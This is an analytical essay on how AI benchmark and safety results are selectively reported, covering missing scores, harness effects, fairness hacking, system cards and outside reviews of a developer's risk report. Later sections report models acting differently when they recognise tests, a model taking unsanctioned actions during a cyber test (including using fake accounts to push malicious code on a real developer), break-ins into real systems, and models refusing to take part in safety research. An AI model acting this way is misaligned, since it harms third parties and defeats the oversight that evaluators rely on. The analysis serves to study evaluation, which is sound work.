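Published scores cannot prove that a developer hid a poor result, because the hidden result would not be among them. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared Indian models with leading foreign ones and found missing scores in nearly every table. They explain that a score may be "not reported" because the developer never ran the test, ran it but didn't publish the result, or left the result out for strategic reasons, or because the test doesn't apply to the model.

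Saturation explains some of the missing scores. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 had no reported score on either. Their developers were probably not hiding bad results, because these models do much better than Sarvam-105B on harder tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.6 scored 94.1% and Sarvam-105B 78.7%.

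Cost is another reason. In an agentic benchmark, the model works through each task with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and one task can take many steps. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains how the company tested a model it released in 2026. For its score on SWE-bench Verified, Meta averaged 15 attempts at each of 500 problems, so this one score required 7,500 attempts.

The products also differ. Baack and colleagues included models that generate images, audio or video, and the developer of a video model has no reason to run a coding test. They do not report how much of the fragmentation would disappear if they compared only similar products.

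Doubts about a benchmark's quality seem to have had little influence on whether developers report it, though they would be a good reason to drop it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. It estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of the questions it reviewed. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in Baack and colleagues' data came after that review.

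Outside testers sometimes supply a score the developer left out, and that score can be a strong one. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain wrote that Anthropic had published no result for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. On September 4, according to the digital agency Tenten, the benchmark's public leaderboard showed Opus 5 tied for first with 74%.

In other cases, outside testers have reported lower scores than the developer did. Google reported between 89.4% and 90.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line, while the testing company Vals AI measured 81.3%. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, which took these figures from a website that collects benchmark results, does not explain the difference. Meta reported 58% for Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, while the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%, according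 to *Life After Llama*. But the two companies tested different modes of the model, so both figures may be correct.

It is easier to find suspicion than proof that developers omit unfavorable scores. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan, a safety researcher, noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four, but had no scores to confirm it.

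### The garden of forking paths

Choosing how to compute a score creates a problem that statisticians call the garden of forking paths. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) explain in *One Model Many Scores* that an analyst makes many decisions between data and result, often with no way to check which option is correct. Different combinations of decisions can lead to different results.

The phrase "forking paths" comes from a paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. They argued that researchers who act in good faith and run only one analysis can still produce false positives if they would have analysed the data differently had the data looked different.

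Suppose an engineer notices that a new model failed a dozen coding tasks because it ran out of time. The engineer reasonably decides that the time limit was unrealistic, extends it and retests the model. The developer may then publish only the second score. But nobody would have looked at the time limit if the model had done well the first time, and nobody checks whether a longer limit would also help rival models.

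In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured how much such freedom matters. They simulated thousands of experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often a researcher with some choice of analysis could find an effect at the 5% significance level.

| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
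| Whether to add ten participants per group if the first 20 show no effect | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take participants' gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four choices | 60.7% |

None of these choices looks like fraud, but each alone roughly doubles the error rate. Together they make a false positive more likely than not, because any option for one can be combined with any option for the others.

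AI developers face similar choices when they decide which metric to use, how many times to run a test and which tasks to exclude. The percentages do not apply directly to these choices, because they depend on how closely the results of the alternative analyses are correlated. Evaluation settings also differ from most choices in the simulations because they can change what is being measured. For example, a longer time limit may allow a model to solve more problems. The higher score is then accurate for that time limit, but comparing it with another model's score under a shorter limit is misleading.

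### How one benchmark produces several scores

In an agentic benchmark, the model works inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argues that the score measures the model and harness together. He cites SWE-agent, a harness whose developers improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model.

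The next table gives pairs of published scores for the same model, or the same underlying model, on the same benchmark. The GPT-4o figures come from Chan and those for Muse Spark from *Life After Llama*. TechSpot reported the scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Princeton's *Provider* lists results for both the "original" and "clean" versions of τ-bench, which tests airline customer service. Marie compared the two companies' tables for AutomationBench, which tests business tasks.

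| Main known difference | Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4o, MMLU | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Looser safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| More elaborate reasoning mode | Muse Spark, Humanity's Last Exam | 39.9% | 58% |
| Version of the task set | Gemini 2.5 Pro, τ-bench (airline) | 52.8% | 71.8% |
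| Company publishing the score | Claude Opus 5, AutomationBench | 26.9% (Anthropic) | 50.3% (Meta) |

Some of these differences are larger than the gap between successive generations of models. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 58.8% on the original τ-bench tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.8% on the clean version. A reader who compared these two scores would conclude that the newer model was much worse, although it scored 6 points higher when both models were tested on the same tasks.

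The higher score in the Muse Spark row, 58%, comes from what Meta calls contemplating mode, in which the system writes solutions, refines them over several rounds and combines them into a final answer. In the ordinary thinking mode, Muse Spark trailed GPT-5.4 (41.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.7%). The higher score would put it well ahead of both, but a fair comparison would let the other two models do the same amount of extra work.

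The number of attempts can matter as much. Some benchmarks use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has an independent probability p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, and a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the model scores 30% with one attempt, 51% with two and 83% with five. Real gains are usually smaller because some problems are much harder than others. A model that solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the rest also scores 30% with one attempt, but only 49% with five. Averaging over several attempts reduces noise but doesn't raise the expected score.

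Meta used pass@5 for one visual reasoning benchmark and pass@2 for a set of abstract puzzles, in each case following the benchmark's own leaderboard or competition. For most other tests it used one attempt or an average. These are sensible choices, but a reader who sees only the table cannot tell which scores allow several attempts.

Meta also repaired the tests for five of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Three of the tests rejected the official solution, and two failed because Meta's computers had no internet access. The repairs seem justified, and Meta followed Google's earlier procedure for the first three. But repairing five problems can change a score by up to 1 percentage point, which is more than the median gain of 0.8 points when a system set a new record on that leaderboard in 2025.

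Even a fair comparison between models requires judgment about which scores to publish. For most tests, Meta published the higher of a rival's reported score and the score Meta measured itself, which favours the rivals. For coding and agentic tests, it used rivals' reported scores where they existed and ran its own tests only where they did not. It acknowledged that its tools and prompts might not get the best results from other companies' models.

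When Meta tested how well models find buttons and other items in screenshots, it gave each model the tool it thought would help that model most. Giving them all the same tool would have been just as defensible and might have produced a different ranking. Meta left out Grok 4.2's score because it suspected that the model used a different coordinate system, which would have made the score unfairly low. Without Meta's explanation, readers could not have distinguished this omission from any other.

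Outsiders cannot always repeat a test even when a developer describes it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google (2026) used the default harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but an internal version of its own harness on SWE-Bench Pro. Readers can use this information to judge how comparable the two scores are with other companies' results, but not to find out how much of the SWE-Bench Pro score came from the harness.

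### Four launches in one week

In the week to September 5, 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models and published scores on DeepSWE. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie points out that these scores did not come from a single controlled experiment, although they look like a single leaderboard.

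Meta's comparison was one of the more careful ones. Tenten reports that Meta tested its model with the same harness as the public DeepSWE leaderboard and took its rivals' scores from that leaderboard. However, the leaderboard gives uncertainty ranges based on repeated runs, while Meta published a single score without a range. Its lead over the two models at the top of the leaderboard was only 1.4 points.

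The AutomationBench results are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie suggests that the companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring, or some combination of these. Opus 5 leads by 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's, so the comparison within each table may be fair.

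Mixing scores from the two tables could reverse a ranking, even though every score had been measured. Suppose another developer's model scored 40% under Meta's conditions. It would trail both rivals in Meta's table, but it would appear to lead them by at least 13 points if its developer took the rivals' scores from Anthropic's table.

Companies combine scores from different sources. Google listed a score of 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and stated that the score came from Anthropic's announcement. Meta listed the same model at 68.3%, and Agarwal and Jain had recorded 70.6% in August. Marie also found that OpenAI's table repeated a row of four Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores exactly as Anthropic had published them and added a score that Google had published for Gemini.

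Marie does not object to reusing scores, which can be fairer than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar or badly tuned harness. He worries that the new model may get the latest harness, the highest reasoning setting and a long search for the best configuration, while its rivals are represented by older scores or lower settings. Meta's *Muse Spark* page partly addresses this by printing each model's reasoning setting beside its name. Similar labels for the harness and benchmark version would make those differences easier to see too.

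Comparing a model with an outdated version of a rival can have the same effect as testing the rival in an unfavourable setting. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. Chan found that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. Anthropic had mentioned higher GPT-4 scores in a footnote, and Chan did not consider its choice unreasonable. From his own use, he still thought Opus was slightly better. He stressed that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because it is difficult to measure a rival's model accurately.

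### Fairness hacking

Fairness metrics, which are numerous and often contradict each other, provide the clearest evidence that having many metrics makes selective reporting easier. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to do this. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the developer keeps one metric and varies the personal attributes tested, such as race, age or marital status. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the developer keeps the attribute and looks for a metric that gives the desired result.

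Intra-metric hacking resembles searching many comparisons for a lucky result. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time, with no bias against anyone. Some attributes still showed large gaps by chance. A test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of the 1,000 attributes on average.

They then trained a simple model on a US survey of medical spending to predict which patients would use a lot of health care. The data contained 134 yes-or-no attributes. The next table shows the gap between racial groups on three metrics, in percentage points. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies heavy users of care, and statistical parity compares how often it predicts heavy use, correctly or not. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for all 134 attributes.

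| Metric | Gap | 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

A gap is statistically significant if its interval does not include zero. All three gaps are significant without the correction, but only the statistical parity gap remains significant with it.

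The correction becomes stricter with each attribute tested, so a company that wants to appear fair has a reason to test irrelevant ones. Doing so can make a racial gap non-significant without changing how the model treats any racial group. Based on the intervals in the table, testing one attribute besides race would be enough to do this for the gap in equal opportunity. For the gap in error rates, it would take roughly 70 attributes.

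Meding and Hagendorff computed 12 metrics for the same model to illustrate inter-metric hacking. Eight metrics indicated bias against Black people, and four indicated bias against white people. When they compared widowed people with everyone else, two metrics indicated bias against widowed people and ten indicated bias against the others. In each comparison, a developer could support either conclusion by choosing which metric to report.

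Chance does not explain all such disagreements. In another simulation, the researchers made the algorithm's accuracy 70 percentage points lower for one group than for the other, yet three of the 12 metrics still showed no significant bias. One was statistical parity, which compares only the total share of each group that is approved. Suppose half of each group should get a loan. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time for one group approves 45% of that group correctly and 5% wrongly, or 50% in total. If it is right 20% of the time for the other group, it approves 10% correctly and 40% wrongly, which is also 50%.

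People can also reach opposite conclusions by using different metrics, without hacking anything. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ. Each side used a metric that supported its position, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of choosing its metric dishonestly.

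### One model evaluated in 28 ways

A developer can choose among results even with a single metric. Simson and colleagues showed this with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis with every combination of reasonable choices. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which compares racial groups on how often the model correctly predicts that someone has insurance and how often it wrongly predicts it. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, and ranges from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (as unfair as possible).

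The researchers varied nine design choices, such as the type of model and whether it could use race as an input, to produce 61,440 models. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways (2 × 2 × 7) without changing its predictions. Each evaluation either compared the white majority with everyone else or compared every racial group separately, and either kept or dropped certain groups. It also used one of seven populations, such as the full test data, citizens only, or residents of Los Angeles or San Francisco only.

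For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, they were 0 and 1. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 when the researchers used all the test data and compared every group separately. Under another of the 28 combinations, it scored 0, the best possible score.

Small groups probably account for much of this spread. If the data for one city include only two insured people from some group, and the model misses both but finds every insured person in another group, the gap between the two success rates is 1. Combining all minorities into one group or dropping the small group can hide such a failure completely.

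Many of the 28 combinations would be hard to defend for a system used across the country, and Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving groups out. The spread therefore shows how much a dishonest developer could gain, and honest evaluators would probably disagree less. But restricted data are common. A widely used COMPAS dataset, for example, covers only one Florida county.

Publishing all 28 scores would show readers how much the result depends on these choices. For large language models, running every combination could take a lot of computation, but a sample may be enough. Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their models to estimate how much each design choice affected fairness, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The sample was much less reliable for ranking the many choices that had little effect.

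### What full disclosure would leave open

A rule requiring developers to publish their scores on every metric they computed would make inter-metric fairness hacking much harder, because readers would see all 12 metrics instead of the one the developer preferred. But developers could still choose the settings behind each score. In Simson and colleagues' study, a developer who reported the only fairness metric in use could still have chosen among 28 scores. The rule also wouldn't reveal results from private variants of the model unless it covered those too.

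Developers would also keep control over what the metrics measure. For example, Meta's table for Muse Spark 1.3 includes an internal index of how well models follow instructions. When a company publishes only its score on an internal test, others cannot run the test or check whether it favors the company's own model.

A developer can publish a weak result without drawing attention to it. The text of Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* highlights tests of software engineering, finance and legal work on which the model does well, but does not mention Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google reported the model's score on that test, 19.1%, elsewhere in its results; Claude Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. As a developer publishes more numbers, readers depend more on its summary to judge which ones matter.

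Meding and Hagendorff warn that reporting every fairness metric may be inappropriate, because the metrics express different ideas of fairness and can contradict each other. They would rather have developers report the metrics they can justify. But they accept that reporting all of them can expose moral assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. A developer who publishes a full list should explain why it disregards some of the results.

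Even if developers disclosed every result, people could still disagree about how to analyse them. Chan describes OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 could help people plan a biological attack, which divided the work into five stages. Experts with access to GPT-4 did better than those without it at all five stages, and students with access did better at three. By Chan's account, adding the stages together gave a statistically significant effect. OpenAI instead treated them as five separate tests, corrected for multiple comparisons and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, so the study tested only one question and needed no correction.

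## What do model cards and safety evaluations show?

Developers publish most of their safety results in model cards and their successors, system cards. Model cards were meant to fill a page or two. System cards describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release and can run to hundreds of pages. If reporting more metrics gives readers better grounds for trusting a model, the benefit should appear in system cards.

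### What model cards were meant to do

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a short record of its intended uses, the metrics its developer chose and why, the data used for testing, and the results for different groups of people and conditions. They wanted results split this way because an average can hide a failure. For example, a face detector that misses 2% of the faces in a group of 950 and 40% in a group of 50 has an overall miss rate of only 3.9%.

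Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. Hiring figures by sex and by race could both have looked acceptable while Black women got no jobs. Mitchell and colleagues therefore intended model cards to report results for combinations of groups as well.

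One of the sample cards covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports four error rates, with 95% intervals, for people of different ages and genders. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Even with only two age groups and two genders, the four error rates produce 16 results for the combined groups.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized, because people disagree about which errors matter. The operator of a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while the people it watches worry about false alarms. Following this recommendation would make it harder for a developer to search 12 fairness metrics and mention only the most flattering. But they do not expect cards to prevent misleading results, because a card's accuracy depends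 on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubt that anyone can soon standardize cards enough to change that, and they recommend combining cards with outside audits and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail.

### Which results affect the release of a model?

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists corrections made two days after publication. Figures in three places named the wrong configuration, and the text gave the wrong effort setting for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. These are small errors, but few readers could check every figure in such a long document. Even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that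 he tries to skip whatever looks as expected.

Readers need to know which results matter for the decision to release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) separates these from other results by heading. OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and uses two levels, High and Critical, to decide what safeguards a model needs.

| Capability | Evaluations tied to a level | Other evaluations |
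|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High and Critical | "Additional informational assessments" |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | "Additional informational assessments" |
| AI self-improvement | High | "Additional informational assessments" |

Four of the seven groups of evaluations help determine a level, and the other three provide background. This division resembles the FDA's distinction between primary and exploratory endpoints in drug trials. Tests of whether safeguards work are in a separate part of the card.

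OpenAI defined the levels before testing the model, but the levels describe what a dangerous model could do, and someone still has to decide which scores show that a model has reached one. The rule for combining tests matters a great deal. Suppose a model is dangerous and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting this. If one positive test is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, the developer will almost certainly apply them. If all ten must be positive, the chance is only 11%, and adding more tests would lower it. Requiring a positive result on every test is therefore reckless when a positive result means that the model is dangerous, although the same rule is cautious when it means that the model is safe.

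Developers also change their thresholds. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from all its models together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the February report. The timing does not show that test results prompted the changes, but readers can't tell whether models have come closer to a threshold without checking whether the threshold itself has changed.

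The evidence behind a rating can change while the rating stays the same. According to ai.rud.is' commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Such tests give good evidence that a model lacks an ability when it fails them, but little evidence of how much further its abilities go once it saturates them. The commentary also reports that Anthropic revised a rating for a past period, concluding that the risk had been higher than it had thought, after it discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons.

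Outside evaluators have run out of hard tests too. METR, a nonprofit that studies how dangerous advanced models could be, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks. Partly from earlier trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied on scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, along with a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic employee and a few tests of its own.

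### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. It tested how easily this could happen by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on ordinary ones.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. Finally, they oriented each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between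 the two rankings.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
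| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks was 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general capability.

A developer who trains a larger model can therefore expect better scores for ethics, truthfulness and alignment with human preferences at the same time. These benchmarks share an error as measures of safety, because their scores all rise with general ability. A single gain in ability could therefore look like three separate improvements in safety. The larger model may also have become more sycophantic and more useful to someone planning an attack. The developer could leave out those two results, or could never have tested for them,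 as happened with sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

The choice of formula can have the same effect as the choice of benchmark. Calibration is one of the seven kinds of metric in HELM, and two common measures of it differed widely in how strongly they correlated with accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96. A more direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

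To see why, suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated. Another is always 100% confident and right 90% of the time, so it is overconfident. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, the Brier score is

calibration error² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A lower score is better. The first model scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. The overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. The Brier score is still useful for comparing two ways of calibrating a single model, because the model's accuracy stays about the same.

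One objection to the paper's argument is that a safety gain is real whatever caused it. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability can improve properties such as truthfulness. In that case, they argue, safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger will not solve, and developers should not claim such gains as special progress on safety.

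The sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024, and such a wide range tends to raise these correlations, just as it strengthens a general factor. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models, an estimate of 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good, since one that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero.

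The correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, a test built from questions that fooled earlier models, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark should report its current correlation with capability, which would help readers judge how much a new result adds.

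### What happens when a model recognizes a test?

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better in tests than in use. Every behavioural test it recognizes, whatever the subject, would then share the same error.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of real situations of some kind. It recognizes a share r of the tests that imitate them, and always behaves well when it does. Then

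measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × q

If q is 20% and r is 90%, the measured rate is 2%. Ten different benchmarks with the same r would all give about 2%, so they would seem to confirm one another, and the scores alone would not reveal the error. More tests would make the estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 20%.

Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. If a new version recognizes 90% of tests and its predecessor recognized 50%, the measured rate falls from 10% to 2% even if the two behave identically in real use.

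Clean results are also weaker evidence when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior is probably below 0.3%. If it recognized 900 of those runs as tests, only the other 100 are informative, and they can only rule out rates above about 3%. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no cases. But Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research, which left fewer chances to observe whether they would sabotage it.

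When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that its automated alignment assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model instead took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

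Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate for this challenge could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. This result does not directly contradict Anthropic's earlier one, because the conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to learn what an attacker could do with them. AISI had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that, by AISI's account, this led the models to make more transgressive attempts. Still, a low average across an automated assessment had not led AISI to expect this behaviour. It discovered the incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

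AISI later replayed the scenario with other models. In October, it found that newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. In the formula, either a lower q or a higher r would produce the same fall in the measured rate. Counting how often a model mentions a test only partly helps to tell these explanations apart, since a model can recognize a test without saying so, or mention one without changing its behaviour.

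Recognition can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought real people could be hurt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. In AISI's replays, however, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief in a simulation cannot be the whole explanation there. Because recognition can make test results either better or worse, an evaluator cannot correct for it by assuming that all results are too favourable.

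### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report uses eight main claims, rather than a single safety score, to assess misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from very low in February.

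Four separate arguments support the claim that misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. They are based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic designed training to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

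Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose a model initially has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and each kind of evidence would look reassuring for every safe model and a third of misaligned ones. One reassuring result lowers the chance to 3.6%, and four independent ones lower it to 0.14%. But if a misaligned model that passed one check would pass all the others for the same reason, the chance would remain 3.6%. Anthropic's arguments probably fall somewhere in between. Knowledge of how a model was trained does not depend on its behaviour in tests, but experience with earlier models does if those models also recognized when they were being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

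In October 2026 METR published an outside review of this section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put less weight on alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

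A conclusion that relies on a model's limited capabilities becomes weaker as models get stronger. METR had found in June that its tasks could no longer put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. That finding concerned software and research tasks, not the ability to cause a catastrophe undetected. But an evaluator that wants to keep relying on limited capabilities will need tests that the next models fail.

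The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of the safeguards supporting their overall rating, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they did not change the rating itself. Readers of the public version could not make the same adjustment, however many of its results they studied.

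Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but they kept their conclusions. They described the review as relatively lightweight because they had seen only the report, not the data behind it.

METR had much wider access for two documents it published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR thus criticized the strength of the evidence on both dangers, even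 where it accepted the rating.

The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. METR published a table listing the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

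| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and METR's own tests | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | Internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Automated research, November | Internal report and extensive company data | Redacted most of the key evidence on the speed of research |

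The reviewers with the most access could publish the smallest share of their evidence, so an outside review can make a conclusion more reliable without making it easier for the public to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgment of the unpublished evidence, but they learn that someone other than the developer has seen it and how much is missing.

Outsiders can also help without reaching any verdict, because preparing data for them can expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by its models through a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. The search had left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling material for METR. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to read, and the company found no other incidents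 of similar or greater severity.

### Outside tests on common scenarios

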